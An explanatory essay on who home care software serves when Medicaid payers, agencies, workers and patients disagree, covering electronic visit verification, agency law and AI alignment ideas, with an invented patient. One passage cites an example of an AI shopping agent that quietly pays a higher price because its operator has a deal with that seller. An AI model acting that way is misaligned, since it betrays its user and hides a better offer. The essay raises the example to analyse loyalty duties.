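# Whose goals home care software serves when payers, agencies, workers and patients disagree

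## Who pays for, arranges and provides home care

Home care helps disabled, ill or older people with everyday tasks at home, such as bathing, dressing, eating and taking medicines. Relatives give much of it unpaid. Paid care usually involves four parties: a payer funds the care, an agency (a firm or charity) employs the workers and sends them out, a worker gives the care, and a patient receives it. In Britain the payer may be a local authority. In the United States it is most often Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, which each state runs under federal rules and funds jointly with the federal government. Medicaid covered nearly two-thirds of American home care spending in 2023, according to *Medicaid Home Care (HCBS) in 2025* (Mohamed, Burns and Watts, 2026).

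Software now handles much of the communication among these parties. It records when workers arrive and leave, helps to fill shifts, and in many programmes calculates a patient's hours of care from an assessment. Each of these steps can favour one party over another.

Over 5 million people use Medicaid home care, according to KFF's *Understanding Medicaid Home Care Amid CMS Focus on Potential Fraud and Abuse* (2026), a brief from an American health policy research organisation. MACPAC's *Medicaid Payment Policies to Support the Home- and Community-Based Services Workforce* (2026), from the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, puts the number at more than 2.5 million in 2021, at a cost of $82.5 billion. KFF finds that the number of users grew by only about 750,000 between 2019 and 2023, so the two bodies must be counting different things. KFF also reports that home care rose from 1%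 of long-term care spending in 1981 to 64% in 2023. Most people would rather stay at home, and in 1999 the Supreme Court ruled in *Olmstead v. L.C.* that keeping disabled people in institutions without justification is discrimination. However, states must still cover nursing homes, while most home care is optional.

### One week

Ruth, an invented patient, is 81, has arthritis and early dementia, and lives alone. Her state pays a private insurer, called a managed care plan, to manage her care. A nurse working for the plan scored how much help Ruth needs with each task and used a table to convert the scores into minutes per day: 35 for bathing and grooming, 15 for dressing, 40 for meals and 30 for the toilet. That makes two hours a day, or 14 hours a week. The minutes are also invented, but *The Care Bureaucracy*, by the labour law scholar Yiran Zhang, describes such task-to-time tables as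 a common tool of state Medicaid programmes.

On Monday the worker, Denise, arrives at eight. She opens an app on her phone, selects Ruth's name and the service, and starts the visit; the phone supplies its GPS position. At ten she ends the visit in the same way. Federal law requires this electronic visit verification (EVV) for Medicaid personal care in the home. EVV records who gave what care to whom, where, on what date and between what times. The federal audit report *Colorado Could Improve Its Electronic Visit Verification System* (HHS OIG, 2026) describes this sequence for Colorado.

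On Wednesday Denise is ill. The coordinator, the agency employee who matches workers to patients, finds a substitute whom Ruth has never met and who can come at eleven, so Ruth's daughter drives over before work to get her mother out of bed. On Thursday Denise goes with Ruth to a clinic and ends the visit there. Because the recorded location does not match Ruth's home address, the software flags the record as an exception, which someone at the agency has to clear before the visit counts as verified. On Friday the agency sends its bills to the plan, which checks each one for a matching visit record.

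Evenings are harder. Ruth needs about 15 minutes of help to get to bed, and no worker will cross town for so short a visit, so her daughter comes back. Zhang describes nearly the same case, in which the worker either puts the patient to bed early, where she may stay for as long as 15 hours, or fills the gap with unpaid time and extra travel.

### How the money moves

Under fee-for-service, the simpler arrangement, the state pays the agency directly for each service. Under managed care, the state pays a plan a fixed sum per member per month. The plan negotiates a rate with the agency, and the agency pays the worker's wage out of that rate. All but 11 states use managed care for at least some home care, as Mohamed and colleagues report, partly because it makes spending predictable. The plan has a reason to authorise fewer hours because it keeps what it does not spend. That reason is weaker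 when too few hours of care lead to a hospital or nursing home stay covered by the same contract.

States also hold down spending. About half of users get their care through waivers (Burns, Wolk and Watts, 2025, *A Look at Waiting Lists for Medicaid Home- and Community-Based Services*), which are federal permissions that let a state offer services to chosen groups and cap the number of people served. People beyond the cap may go on a waiting list. KFF's *States’ Management of Medicaid Home Care Spending in 2026* (2026) reports that 46 of 49 responding states limit enrolment or spending in waivers, and 43 limit the cost of particular services.

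Payers often don't know what home care workers earn. Some states told KFF they knew the rates they paid agencies but not the rates workers received, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Where states stand with Medicaid home care*. MACPAC has recommended that the federal government require states to report hourly wages. From 2030, an existing federal rule will require at least 80% of Medicaid waiver payments for personal care and similar services to go to care workers' pay and benefits.

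### What each party wants, and what it can do

Payers want to pay only for care that took place, at a predictable cost, and to keep patients out of institutions. They also have the most ways to enforce their goals. Texas HHSC's *Electronic Visit Verification Policy Handbook* (2025), the rulebook of the state's health commission, allows payers to deny a bill, recover money already paid, demand corrective action or end an agency's contract. States, in turn, answer to the federal government as their own payer. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal body that oversees Medicaid, told Minnesota that it would withhold at least $515 million a quarter until the state met federal requirements on fraud. Minnesota appealed. Meanwhile, KFF reports, the state stopped admitting new providers to 13 high-risk services and increased its checks on bills before payment,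 so the federal pressure reached agencies within weeks.

An agency wants payers to pay its bills, and it wants to staff its visits at a wage the payer's rate can support. If it cannot manage both, it can refuse patients. In a 2021 survey of organisations serving people with intellectual or developmental disabilities, which MACPAC cites, 77% had turned away new referrals because they lacked staff.

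Workers mainly want pay for all the time the job takes, steady hours and short journeys. Denise has little formal say. Zhang argues that workers usually know the patient's condition best, yet programmes commonly leave them out of decisions about care and give them no regular channel to the nurses and administrators who make those decisions. Workers can leave, and 40 to 60% of them do each year. Between 2008 and 2020 the workforce grew by an average of 4% a year, while the number of Medicaid home care patients grew by 10% a year. This scarcity has given workers less leverage than one would expect. An agency can raise wages only as far as the payer's rate allows, so it often cannot resolve a worker's complaint about pay on its own.

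Ruth wants to get up and go to bed at her own times, with help from someone she knows. She can ask the agency for a different worker. She can also contest her care hours, but she has to produce documents, often medical ones, and go through another assessment. Her daughter wants some relief and supplies the care whenever the arrangement fails, but Medicaid defines the patient as the sole beneficiary. According to Zhang, the system treats relatives at best as incidental beneficiaries and at worst as free-riders. The daughter's main leverage is that she could stop providing care, but she is unlikely to do so.

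### Agency care and self-direction

In the agency-run care described so far, the agency sets the schedule, assigns and manages the worker and decides the wage. The main alternative is self-direction, in which the patient, or a representative such as a relative, acts as the employer. MACPAC's *Self-Direction for Home- and Community-Based Services* (2025) distinguishes two powers that a state may grant. Employer authority lets the patient recruit, hire, train, schedule, supervise and dismiss the worker. Budget authority lets the patient decide how to divide an approved sum between wages and other goods and services. A separate firm normally runs the payroll, and in some versions it is the legal employer while the patient directs the daily work.

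More than 1.5 million people directed their own care in 2023, 87% more than in 2013. *Medicaid's Home Care Support for Family Caregivers in 2025* (Burns, Wolk and Watts, 2026) found that every state that answered KFF's 2025 survey except Alaska permits self-direction in some form, and that every responding state pays family caregivers in some circumstances. Ruth's daughter might therefore become her paid worker.

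Self-direction lets the patient set the schedule. An adviser called a support broker helps and, under the federal guidance in CMS's *Self-Directed Services*, takes direction from the patient, not the payer. Control over the number of hours mostly stays where it was. In some states, the managed care plan still decides how many hours a patient may direct, within the state's spending caps. The patient also takes on duties to the payer. In Texas, for example, a self-directing employer who fails to use the verification system may lose the right to self-direct.

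The best-known test of self-direction was the Cash and Counseling demonstration, in which Medicaid patients in Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey volunteered to receive a cash allowance and counselling in place of agency care. They reported higher satisfaction, fewer unmet needs and fewer problems such as bedsores than patients with agency care. Their home care also cost more. In Arkansas and New Jersey, the researchers attributed the difference to agency patients not getting all the care they were due. Nearly a quarter of the Arkansas patients due agency care received no personal care in the first year, and the rest got 68% of the hours for which they qualified. MACPAC notes that self-direction would have cost slightly less than agency care if everyone had received the hours in their care plans. Patients can therefore get far fewer hours than a payer approves, and a payer's saving may come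 entirely from missed visits.

### Three jobs for the software

People in the trade often speak of home care software as one thing. It does three jobs, which answer to different buyers.

Verifying visits is primarily the payer's job, even where the agency buys the software. MACPAC's *Electronic Visit Verification for Personal Care Services* (2019) lists five arrangements: the agency picks the vendor, the managed care plan picks it, the state builds its own system, the state requires a single outside vendor, or the state offers a system and lets others keep theirs. Colorado and Texas use the last arrangement. HHAeXchange supplies the Texas state system and also supplies Ohio Medicaid, while Georgia Medicaid's *Approved Third-Party Vendor List* names more than 30 alternatives. An agency in such a state can compare screens and prices but has much less choice about the rules. In Texas, the payers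 write the verification policy, and every vendor must follow the state's business rules, whoever its customer is. Vendors want to win and keep contracts, so they have good reason to attend to whoever can remove them from the approved list.

The agency schedules visits, or the patient does in self-direction. The agency enters which workers are free, what they can do and how far they may travel, and the software proposes or checks a rota. The same product may also verify visits. HHS OIG describes Colorado's system as a tool for scheduling, monitoring visits and confirming claims. Combining scheduling and verification saves typing, but it can also mean that visits are checked against the schedule. The Texas system makes this comparison, where there is a schedule, before it passes a visit record automatically. The payer may then treat a change that suits Ruth and Denise as a discrepancy.

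The state or the plan sets the hours. States develop the assessment tools, and nurses or other staff apply them. Some of these tools are barely software, just a questionnaire and a sum, but setting hours determines more of Ruth's week than the other two jobs combined. In addition to the individual assessment, 34 states cap the amount of personal care a patient may receive under at least one waiver, according to ADvancing States' *States’ Management of Medicaid Home Care Spending Ahead of H.R. 1 Effects*, which summarises KFF's 2025 survey. The agency's scheduler must then stay within Ruth's 14 hours, and the payer checks the agency's bills against them. In agency-run care, neither the patient nor the worker buys or configures the tools for any of these three jobs.

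### Some terms from AI alignment

AI safety researchers have terms for the gap between what people want from a system and what it does. These terms suit home care software well, including software that doesn't use AI.

*Alignment* is the match between a system's behaviour and the goals of the people it ought to serve. An *objective* is the quantity that a system tries to maximise or minimise, such as the total minutes workers spend travelling between homes. A *constraint* is a condition that limits which solutions are acceptable, such as that no worker can be in two homes at once or that Ruth can have no more than 14 hours a week. The *specification* is the whole set of rules, measures and weights by which people tell a system what to do, and the nurse's table of minutes is part of one. A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for what people want. The plan wants Ruth washed, fed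 and safe, but it can check only that a phone was at her address from eight to ten. Proxies can fail even when the technology works. MACPAC reports that Ohio found a case in which the patient had ended the visit but the worker stayed clocked in until the end of the shift.

Some goals are much easier to specify than others. Zhang argues that legislators funded home care mainly as a cheaper substitute for nursing homes, and that there is no agreed definition of its positive value that an accountability system could use, so nothing balances cost control and fraud prevention. This is slightly overstated, since MACPAC's framework for judging Medicaid payment includes measures of access, quality and patients' experience of care. Still, a payer can refuse a bill within seconds because a clock-in is missing, and nothing comparable happens when Ruth spends 15 hours in bed.

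Calling any of this software aligned means saying whom it is aligned with, and in Ruth's week there are several possibilities. The minutes in the table suit the plan's budget, the substitute at eleven suits the agency's rota, and the flag on the clinic visit suits the payer's auditors. What in the system decides when these parties want different things?

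## What makes someone a principal

Economists, lawyers and AI researchers all use the word *principal* for the party the software has to answer to, but they define it differently. Ruth is a principal under some of their definitions but not others.

### The economic definition

The legal scholar Deborah DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, takes the standard economic definition from Michael Jensen and William Meckling. One or more people, the principals, get somebody else, the agent, to do a job for them and leave some of the decisions to the agent. The agent usually knows things that the principal does not. Economists call the problem *hidden information* when the principal cannot tell what the agent is like, as when a worker overstates her experience to get hired, and *hidden action* when the principal cannot see what the agent does, as when nobody at the agency knows how long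 a worker stayed. *Agency loss* is the gap between the result the principal wanted and the one it gets.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a mine owner who cannot see how hard a miner works. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one in three to two in three; otherwise the find is worth $500. The miner's basic wage is zero. Without a bonus, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. Promising $100 for a large find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433. The bonus works because the owner can see the gold, whereas a home care payer has only a proxy, the position of the worker's phone.

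Home care rarely has a single principal. An agency may bill several plans, each with its own rules, while the state regulates the agency. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) analyzes what happens when several principals try to influence one agent without coordinating. Some of these arrangements are *delegated*, as when several manufacturers choose to sell through the same broker. Others are *intrinsic*, as when a firm already makes decisions that matter to both state and federal governments, and each can tax or regulate it.

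In their model, each principal offers the agent a payment that depends on the outcome, and the agent cares only about the total. Any principal can therefore cancel the others' offers and substitute its own. Write *q* for what each outcome is worth to one principal, *z* for what the other principals have offered between them, *y* for the total payment the agent will face, and *π* for the probabilities of the outcomes. The principal picks the total, and with it the agent's action, that maximises

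*π* · (*q* + *z* − *y*)

where the dot means multiplying each outcome's probability by its value and adding up the results. In equilibrium, no principal wants a different total. It follows that the principals never overpay for the action they get: if a cheaper total would produce the same action, any one of them could switch to it and keep the difference. They may still get the wrong action. If hidden action would cost the principals nothing when they cooperated, they do just as well acting separately. If it would cost them something even when they cooperated, acting separately generally makes the result worse.

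"Efficient" in this model means efficient for the parties who can pay. Suppose a software vendor can make its location check tight or loose. A tight check is worth $8,000 a year to the plan, and a loose one is worth $5,000 a year to the agency (the figures are invented). The plan outbids the agency, so the vendor makes the check tight, which is the better outcome for the plan and agency combined. But if the tight check also costs workers and patients $6,000 a year in lost time, it is worse overall than the loose one by $3,000. The vendor still keeps it tight because workers and patients have nothing to offer the vendor.

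Bernheim and Whinston describe principals as parties whom the agent's choice affects, but every principal in their model can offer the agent a payment. Ruth is affected by the agent's choice but has no payment to offer, so the model doesn't include her. DeMott likewise observes that economists use "principal" and "agent" for many relationships in which one person's conduct affects another's interests.

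### The legal definition

Lawyers use "principal" more narrowly. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from the American Law Institute's authoritative summary of American common law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning one that carries a duty of loyalty. It arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will represent them and be under their control, and the agent accepts the role. The agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions and act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship.

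Control separates an agent from someone who looks after another person's interests. DeMott (2015) explains in *Defining agency and its scope* that an agent is an extension of the principal, whereas some other fiduciaries act as substitutes who must judge what is best for a beneficiary. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California ballot measure were not agents of the state or its people when they defended the measure in court, because they answered to nobody and owed nobody loyalty. By the same reasoning, Ruth's managed care plan is not her agent, even though it manages her care, because she cannot direct it. An employee is an agent whose principal has the right to control how the work gets done, so Denise is the agency's agent, although she spends her mornings with Ruth.

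An agent may serve two principals with opposed interests, but must not deal with a principal on behalf of an adverse party without that principal's consent. To get that consent, the agent must act in good faith, disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, and deal fairly. The consent must cover a specific act, or a type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. An agent who acts for both sides of a transaction owes these duties to each, and must tell each that it also acts for the other. DeMott adds that consent is a question of fact, so an agent cannot plead that the principal would have agreed if asked.

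Courts sometimes infer consent from the way a trade works. In *Gentieu v. Tony Stone/Images Chicago*, the court held that a photographer who specialised in babies had accepted that her picture library would also work for her competitors. A New York court was stricter in *Rivkin v. Century 21*, holding that a broker who acts for two buyers bidding on the same property must tell both and get their consent, because no one can negotiate the best price for each of them. A home care coordinator is in much the same position when two patients want the same worker at eight, but the rule does not protect the patients because the coordinator works for the agency, not for them.

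Software cannot be an agent in this sense. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that human agents consent to the role and can face penalties for misconduct, neither of which is true of software. They still think the duty of loyalty identifies a problem that computer scientists have neglected. In their example, a shopping program finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys it at the higher price because the company that runs the program has a deal with that seller. The buyer may never learn of the cheaper offer. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) recommends using agency law as a list of harms to avoid rather than applying it directly to software.

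### The definition in AI alignment

In alignment research, a principal is whoever's goals a system should serve. This definition doesn't require hiring or consent, so who counts as a principal depends on what *should* means, and writers interpret it differently. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating AI agents, defines a principal as anyone on whose behalf an agent acts and to whom it is accountable, which is close to the legal definition. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a system's developer, the organisation that deploys it, its operator and its user may all have a claim on its behaviour, and that choosing among them is partly a matter of governance.

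Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish between *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effect on others, and *social alignment*, in which it considers the welfare of everyone it affects. Both ideas are useful, but using one word for an operator and for everyone affected causes confusion. For home care software, it is clearer to call someone a *principal* if the system should act on that person's instructions or goals, and an *affected party*, like Ruth's daughter, if the system affects their interests without taking their instructions.

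Other roles overlap with that of a principal. A funder who attaches conditions to the money becomes a principal, but someone who leaves an unconditional bequest to a home care charity does not. A user operates the system. Denise taps the screen and the nurse enters the scores, but neither decides what the system is for. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) makes a related distinction between the person an AI agent represents and the person it is talking to, such as a woman selling her car and a buyer who asks for her lowest price. A beneficiary is someone the arrangement exists to help, whether or not they have any control over it. An employer directs a worker but may have no say over the software the worker has to use.

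### Five tests

Five questions help sort the parties: who pays for a system, who instructs it, who can change it, who it is meant to benefit, and who bears the consequences of its errors. The table applies them to visit verification for agency-run care in a state, such as Texas, that offers its own system and also approves others.

| Party | Pays for it | Instructs it | Can change it | Benefits from it | Bears its errors |
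|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Yes, for the state system | Yes, writes the rules | Yes | Yes, as a check on bills | When a false visit passes |
| Agency | Yes, if it buys its own | Only within the payer's rules | Can change vendor, not rules | Partly, as proof for its bills | When a real visit fails |
| Worker | No | No, only enters data | No | Partly, as proof of attendance | When she has to account for a wrong record |
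| Patient | No | No | No | Partly, if it exposes missed visits | When a missed visit passes |

The payer meets the first four tests. Software that an agency buys for itself still has to apply the state's rules, so who can change a system is a better guide to whom it serves than who paid for it. Different errors hurt different parties. The payer stands to lose money when the system accepts time that nobody worked, as in the Ohio case of the worker who stayed clocked in. The agency may go unpaid when the system flags a real visit, such as Thursday's trip to the clinic.

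Who meets each test depends on the software's job. For scheduling, the agency pays, gives the instructions, can change the settings and benefits from a full rota. When Wednesday's substitute came late, Ruth bore the consequences, as did her daughter, who meets none of the other tests. For setting hours, the state or the plan pays for the assessment and can revise it, but Ruth meets the benefit test because Medicaid defines her as the sole beneficiary. She suffers if the score is too low, and the payer overspends if it is too high.

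So one party can control a system that exists for another. Writing about AI assistants in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that a developer owes users loyalty, care, good faith and candour if it controls matters central to their welfare and has led them to rely on it. Organisations that share the control also share the duties. Control alone does not create these duties. An employer has considerable control over an employee's interests without being a fiduciary. The party in control must also have undertaken, explicitly or by implication, to act in the other person's interest. If the argument carries over to home care, it fits the hours assessment fairly well, because the nurse is there to find out how much help Ruth needs. It fits verification badly, because nobody has led Ruth to believe that the clock-in app acts for her.

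### The patient as employer

Self-direction is the hardest case. Suppose Ruth leaves the agency and becomes Denise's legal employer. In law, Denise is now Ruth's agent.

One morning, Ruth asks Denise to help her wash and dress at her daughter's house. The instruction is lawful, and Denise follows it. The app compares the phone's position with Ruth's home address, as before, and flags the visit. Ruth can choose the time, the place and the worker, but she cannot change the rule or tell the software to accept the visit. The payer controls both the rule and the money for Denise's wages.

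On the five tests, the payer still funds the verification system, instructs it, can change it and gets most of the benefit. But the system's errors now affect Ruth more directly, because there is no agency between her and the payer. If a bad record delays Denise's pay, Ruth may lose her worker. Ruth is Denise's principal but an affected party in relation to the verification software, and in a state like Texas she can lose self-direction for failing to use it.

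Denise now faces something like common agency, because Ruth can dismiss her and the payer can refuse to fund the visit. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, Ruth could offset the payer's incentive with one of her own, such as a promise to pay for any visit the payer rejects. She would need private money for that, and few people on Medicaid have much to spare.

Ruth's choice of self-direction is good evidence that she prefers it to agency care, but poor evidence that she agrees with the clock-in rule. Federal law requires verification of Medicaid personal care in the home under either arrangement, so she never had an unverified option. The objection that she accepted the rules by choosing self-direction still has some merit, since people who spend public money can expect to account for it. Contracts can also narrow what one party owes another, even between agent and principal. DeMott describes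 auction houses that lawfully cancelled sales to the seller's disadvantage because the seller's contract had reserved that right.

The people around Ruth may also have divided loyalties. The payroll firm pays Denise for Ruth while applying the payer's rules, and if it is legally an agent of both, it must tell each about the other. Ruth's dementia is a further difficulty because, in agency law, a person can act as a principal only while she has the capacity to act for herself. If she loses that capacity permanently, her agent's authority ends once the agent knows, unless a written instrument provides otherwise. Her daughter might then become her representative. If the daughter were also the paid worker, she could end up approving her own hours. Ruth's informed consent might have excused this conflict, but she could no longer give it.

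### Relative principals

If Ruth can be a principal for one purpose and not for another, it makes little sense to call a system aligned without saying with whom. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, builds a general argument on this point. It has six premises:

1. A system is aligned relative to somebody's goals, and the usual phrase "human values" leaves open whose.
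2. Using AI is a form of delegation, in which a human principal gives a task to an artificial agent. Misalignment can arise when the agent's objective differs from the principal's true objective, or when one of them has information that the other lacks.
3. An artificial agent has no values of its own. People program its objective, and they cannot specify it completely.
4. The principals include *shareholders*, who build, deploy, regulate, use or profit from the system, and *stakeholders*, whom it affects.
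5. These people want conflicting things. As their number grows, the goals they all share shrink to ideas such as fairness, which are too abstract to program.
6. Faults in the objective, in the information and in the choice of principals can each arise without the others, so repairing one does not guarantee repair of the rest.

LaCroix concludes that a system can be misaligned even if it performs almost perfectly and everyone can see what it does, because it may serve one group of principals at the expense of others. On this view, alignment is always partial and is a matter of governance, since institutions have to decide whose goals count and who can contest the result.

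LaCroix also predicts that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread more widely and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the easy case because it has a narrow task and few direct stakeholders. Home care supports only part of this prediction. Visit verification software also has a very narrow task, but the parties involved still disagree about it, so principals can conflict even when a system isn't general.

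### Can software work well and still be misaligned?

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Verification software could record every visit accurately, apply the payer's rules without a mistake, show everyone how it does so, and still flag Ruth's trip to the clinic. If everyone affected is a principal, that software is misaligned with Ruth. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, it has direct alignment with the payer but may lack social alignment.

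This is partly a dispute about words, but it affects the remedy. If Ruth is a principal whom the designers left out, she should have a say in the rules. If she is an affected party, she may instead need protection from the rules, such as a limit on what the payer can demand or compensation when the record is wrong. Korinek and Balwit expect social alignment to come mainly from outside pressure on operators, through laws, social norms, markets and technical design.

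The fourth premise also counts too many parties as principals. Verification affects an agency that bills for visits that never took place, and rightly works against that agency's interests. LaCroix can answer that institutions decide whose interests carry authority, but then a political decision makes a party a principal, and being affected is not enough. LaCroix also puts regulators, end users and consumers among the shareholders, and expects the most serious misalignment where stakeholders are a separate group. This grouping is awkward in home care, where "consumer" is a common word for a patient, because Ruth would be in the same group as the state that limits her hours.

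*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) sets a stricter condition. An assistant is misaligned if it *disproportionately* favours one party (the AI agent, its user, its developer or society) at another's expense, and a fair public process should supply the principles for judging what is disproportionate. A fraudulent agency would have little claim under such principles. A disappointed patient would not always be a sign of misalignment, because if two patients want Denise at eight, one of them has to wait even under a fair schedule.

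LaCroix's claim is most convincing for the table of minutes that sets Ruth's hours. Even if the table is public and the nurse applies it correctly, a patient can still spend 15 hours in bed because there is no short evening visit. The claim does not depend here on counting everyone affected as a principal, because by law the programme exists for the patient's benefit.

It is less clear whether the fault lies in the choice of principals or in a badly written objective. Two of Korinek and Balwit's examples suggest how to tell. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves out race to avoid bias, but the program infers race from names and addresses. That is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not want the result. Mark's case is a failure of social alignment, because he builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is polarising them,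 and changes nothing. The same test applies to a state that learns about the 15 hours in bed. If the state adds an allowance for short evening visits, the table was badly specified. If it decides that such visits cost too much and leaves the table alone, the table serves the payer's goals over the patient's.

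## The visit verification law and the evidence on fraud

In 2016, the U.S. Congress required states to verify Medicaid home visits electronically or lose some of their federal funding. The requirement is in section 12006 of the 21st Century Cures Act, *Electronic Visit Verification System Required for Personal Care Services*. Its supporters justify it mainly as a defence against fraud, which is real but hard to measure. Congress also included protections for patients, workers and agencies, but these are much harder to enforce than the funding cut.

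### What section 12006 requires

An EVV system has to record the six facts that Denise's app captured on Monday: the service, the patient, the worker, the date, the location, and the start and end times. None of them measures the quality of care, though states may add requirements on quality.

The requirement has applied to personal care since 2020, a year later than Congress first planned, and to home health care, such as nursing at home, since 2023. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the federal guidance for states, excludes group homes and similar places where staff are available around the clock, but includes any service that starts or stops at the patient's home, so the requirement covers Ruth's trip to the clinic.

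The federal minimum is fairly lenient. A state has to capture only where the service started and stopped. It need not use GPS, and CMS mentions a common alternative in which the worker checks in and out from a telephone at the patient's home. A record showing that Denise started at Ruth's home and finished at the clinic would satisfy this guidance. The flag on Thursday's visit came from a stricter rule. CMS permits such rules because states may collect more information to control fraud, waste and abuse.

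A state without EVV loses part of the federal share of its spending on these services. For personal care, the cut began at 0.25 percentage points and reached 1 point in 2023. For home health care, the cut follows the same steps and reaches 1 point in 2027. Suppose a state spends $300 million a year on personal care and the federal government normally pays half. A 1-point cut lowers the federal share from 50% to 49%, which costs the state $3 million a year.

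Under the law, the federal government also pays 90% of the cost of designing and installing a system and 75% of the cost of running it, but only if the state or its contractor operates the system. Section 12006 does not require a uniform system, so states may still let agencies choose their own software. CMS has no authority to pay agencies this higher rate, though it suggests that states could include the cost of devices in what they pay for care.

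### The protections and their remedies

Each state must consult agencies to ensure that its system is "minimally burdensome", takes account of systems already in use and follows federal privacy law. It must also consider input from patients, family caregivers and workers, gathered through a stakeholder process, and offer workers training. This favors agencies over patients and workers, because only the consultation with agencies is explicitly meant to keep the burden low. Congress did not define "minimally burdensome" or specify whose burden it meant.

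Section 12006 ends with rules for interpreting it. Courts and officials may not read the section to limit the choice of provider, constrain patients' selection of a caregiver or "impede the manner in which care is delivered".

That wording limits only the meaning of section 12006 itself. If Ruth's state refuses to pay for visits that end away from her home, she can point out that section 12006 does not require the refusal. But the state may have adopted the policy under its own powers, which the rule of construction does not forbid.

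Congress attached money to verification but, with one temporary exception, not to the protections, though this does not by itself mean that the payer's goal must prevail. A state that requires EVV keeps its full federal share even if it ignores the duty to consult or builds a system that everyone hates. The exception let a state postpone the cut for a year if it had run into unavoidable delays and had made a good faith effort to comply with the consultation duties as well as the technology requirements. CMS gave the vast majority of states this extension for personal care, according to HHS OIG's *Electronic Visit Verification System for Medicaid In-Home Services* (2022), a page on a series of audits by the inspector general of the federal health department. The extension covered only 2020 for personal care and 2023 for home health care, so it no longer gives states a financial reason to consult.

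Section 12006 has no complaints procedure for someone who believes that a state has broken its duties, no penalty for a burdensome system and no express right to sue. In 2018 Congress added a non-binding "sense of Congress" that CMS should hold a public meeting and keep listening to stakeholders to mitigate any adverse outcomes. A patient may have remedies under other laws, for example if a state cuts her care without a fair hearing. CMS might also step in, because it can withhold money from a state that fails to comply substantially with Medicaid requirements. It turned to that power in 2026 out of concern about fraud.

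The funding cut cannot explain *strict* verification, because a state can avoid the cut with telephone check-ins and forgiving rules. If it demands GPS and exact matches, it must have other reasons, such as its own savings or fear of federal auditors. Auditors seem to matter more than the cut, judging by the sums in Colorado. A 1-percentage-point cut would have cost the state about $3 million a year on the personal care that HHS OIG audited in 2026. The auditors recommended that the state refund $8.1 million and left CMS to decide whether another $45.7 million was allowable.

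### The payer's case

Payers have good reasons to want visits verified, and patients share some of them. Hospital staff would notice if a nurse failed to turn up, but Ruth, who has dementia, is usually alone with Denise during visits. If Denise skips Tuesday's visit, Ruth may not remember by Friday, may not know whom to tell, or may say nothing because she is afraid of losing Denise. KFF also attributes the risk of fraud partly to the home setting and partly to patients who may be less able to speak up for themselves.

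To check a bill, a payer also needs to know who provided the care and when. The National Law Review reports that HHS OIG has recommended that every personal care claim include the dates of service and the worker's identity, and that states either enrol or register all workers. OIG also wanted states to have data to identify personal care bills for periods when the patient was living in an institution. A payer can't tell from a bill for 60 hours in March that the patient spent the second week in hospital, but it can compare a bill with dates against the hospital's.

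A missed visit can be dangerous for someone who cannot get to the toilet alone, and a quick alert could bring a substitute the same morning. HHS OIG lists questionable quality of care, along with improper payments and fraud, among the weaknesses that led to EVV. Paying for a visit that nobody made can also keep someone else on a waiting list.

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected EVV to save $290 million over ten years, according to Carr in *The Real Story Behind Electronic Visit Verification*. Congress used this projected saving as a "pay for" to offset other spending in the same bill. Carr calls rampant fraud in personal care a myth and suspects that software vendors lobbied for a market, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate the figure. But the figure is a forecast made before the law took effect, not evidence that the money was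 saved.

HHS OIG's work plan, as quoted by Home Health Care News, also warns that EVV "could increase the risk that Medicaid beneficiaries' needs are not being met".

### Fraud, improper payments and missing paperwork

Figures on fraud in home care often include things that are not fraud. *Fraud* is deliberate deception to get money. If Denise clocks in from her own kitchen and never visits Ruth, that is fraud. An *improper payment* is one the payer should not have made or one for the wrong amount, regardless of intent. If Ruth's agency mistakenly bills the higher rate for a neighbouring county, the payment is improper. *Missing paperwork* means nobody can produce a record the rules require. Denise may have done everything on the care plan, but the agency has lost the proof of her background check.

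Auditors count payments with missing paperwork as improper. HHS OIG cites federal guidance that requires reviewers to treat a payment as an error if they lack the documents to tell whether it was proper. Colorado objected that such gaps do not show that workers missed visits or were unfit to make them. HHS OIG replied that without the documents the state could not show that eligible workers had provided the care, which might put patients at risk. The rule is a reasonable way to decide who pays when a record is missing, since the state and its agencies were responsible for keeping it, but the resulting error counts are a poor estimate of how many visits never took place.

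The Colorado audit covered personal care between July 2023 and June 2024. HHS OIG sampled 160 claim lines, which are bill entries that each cover one or more visits. Some lines had several problems.

| Problem | Claim lines out of 160 | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agency entered a visit by hand | 62 | Forgotten clock-in, broken phone or no visit |
| Visit missing from EVV | 17 | Lost record or no visit |
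| No location recorded | 16 | Blank field, software fault or no visit |
| Location flag that nobody resolved | 16 | Trip to a clinic, software fault or no visit |
| No proof of a timely background check | 23 | Lost file or unchecked worker |
| More time billed than timesheets supported | 14 | Billing mistake or fraud |
| Rate too high | 8 | Wrong county's rate |
| No approved plan on file for a self-directing patient | 4 | Lost file or care that started too early |

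The first four problems concern verification, and 91 of the lines had at least one of them. From this, HHS OIG estimated that 52% of the 1.3 million lines in the programme failed to meet verification requirements. One bad record is enough to fail a line that covers a month of visits, so the estimate does not mean that half of all visits were suspect. Colorado complained that agencies entered only 19 to 25% of visits by hand, against 38% in the sample, but the figures may be consistent. If agencies entered one visit in five by hand, at random, 36% of lines with two visits would include at least one such entry.

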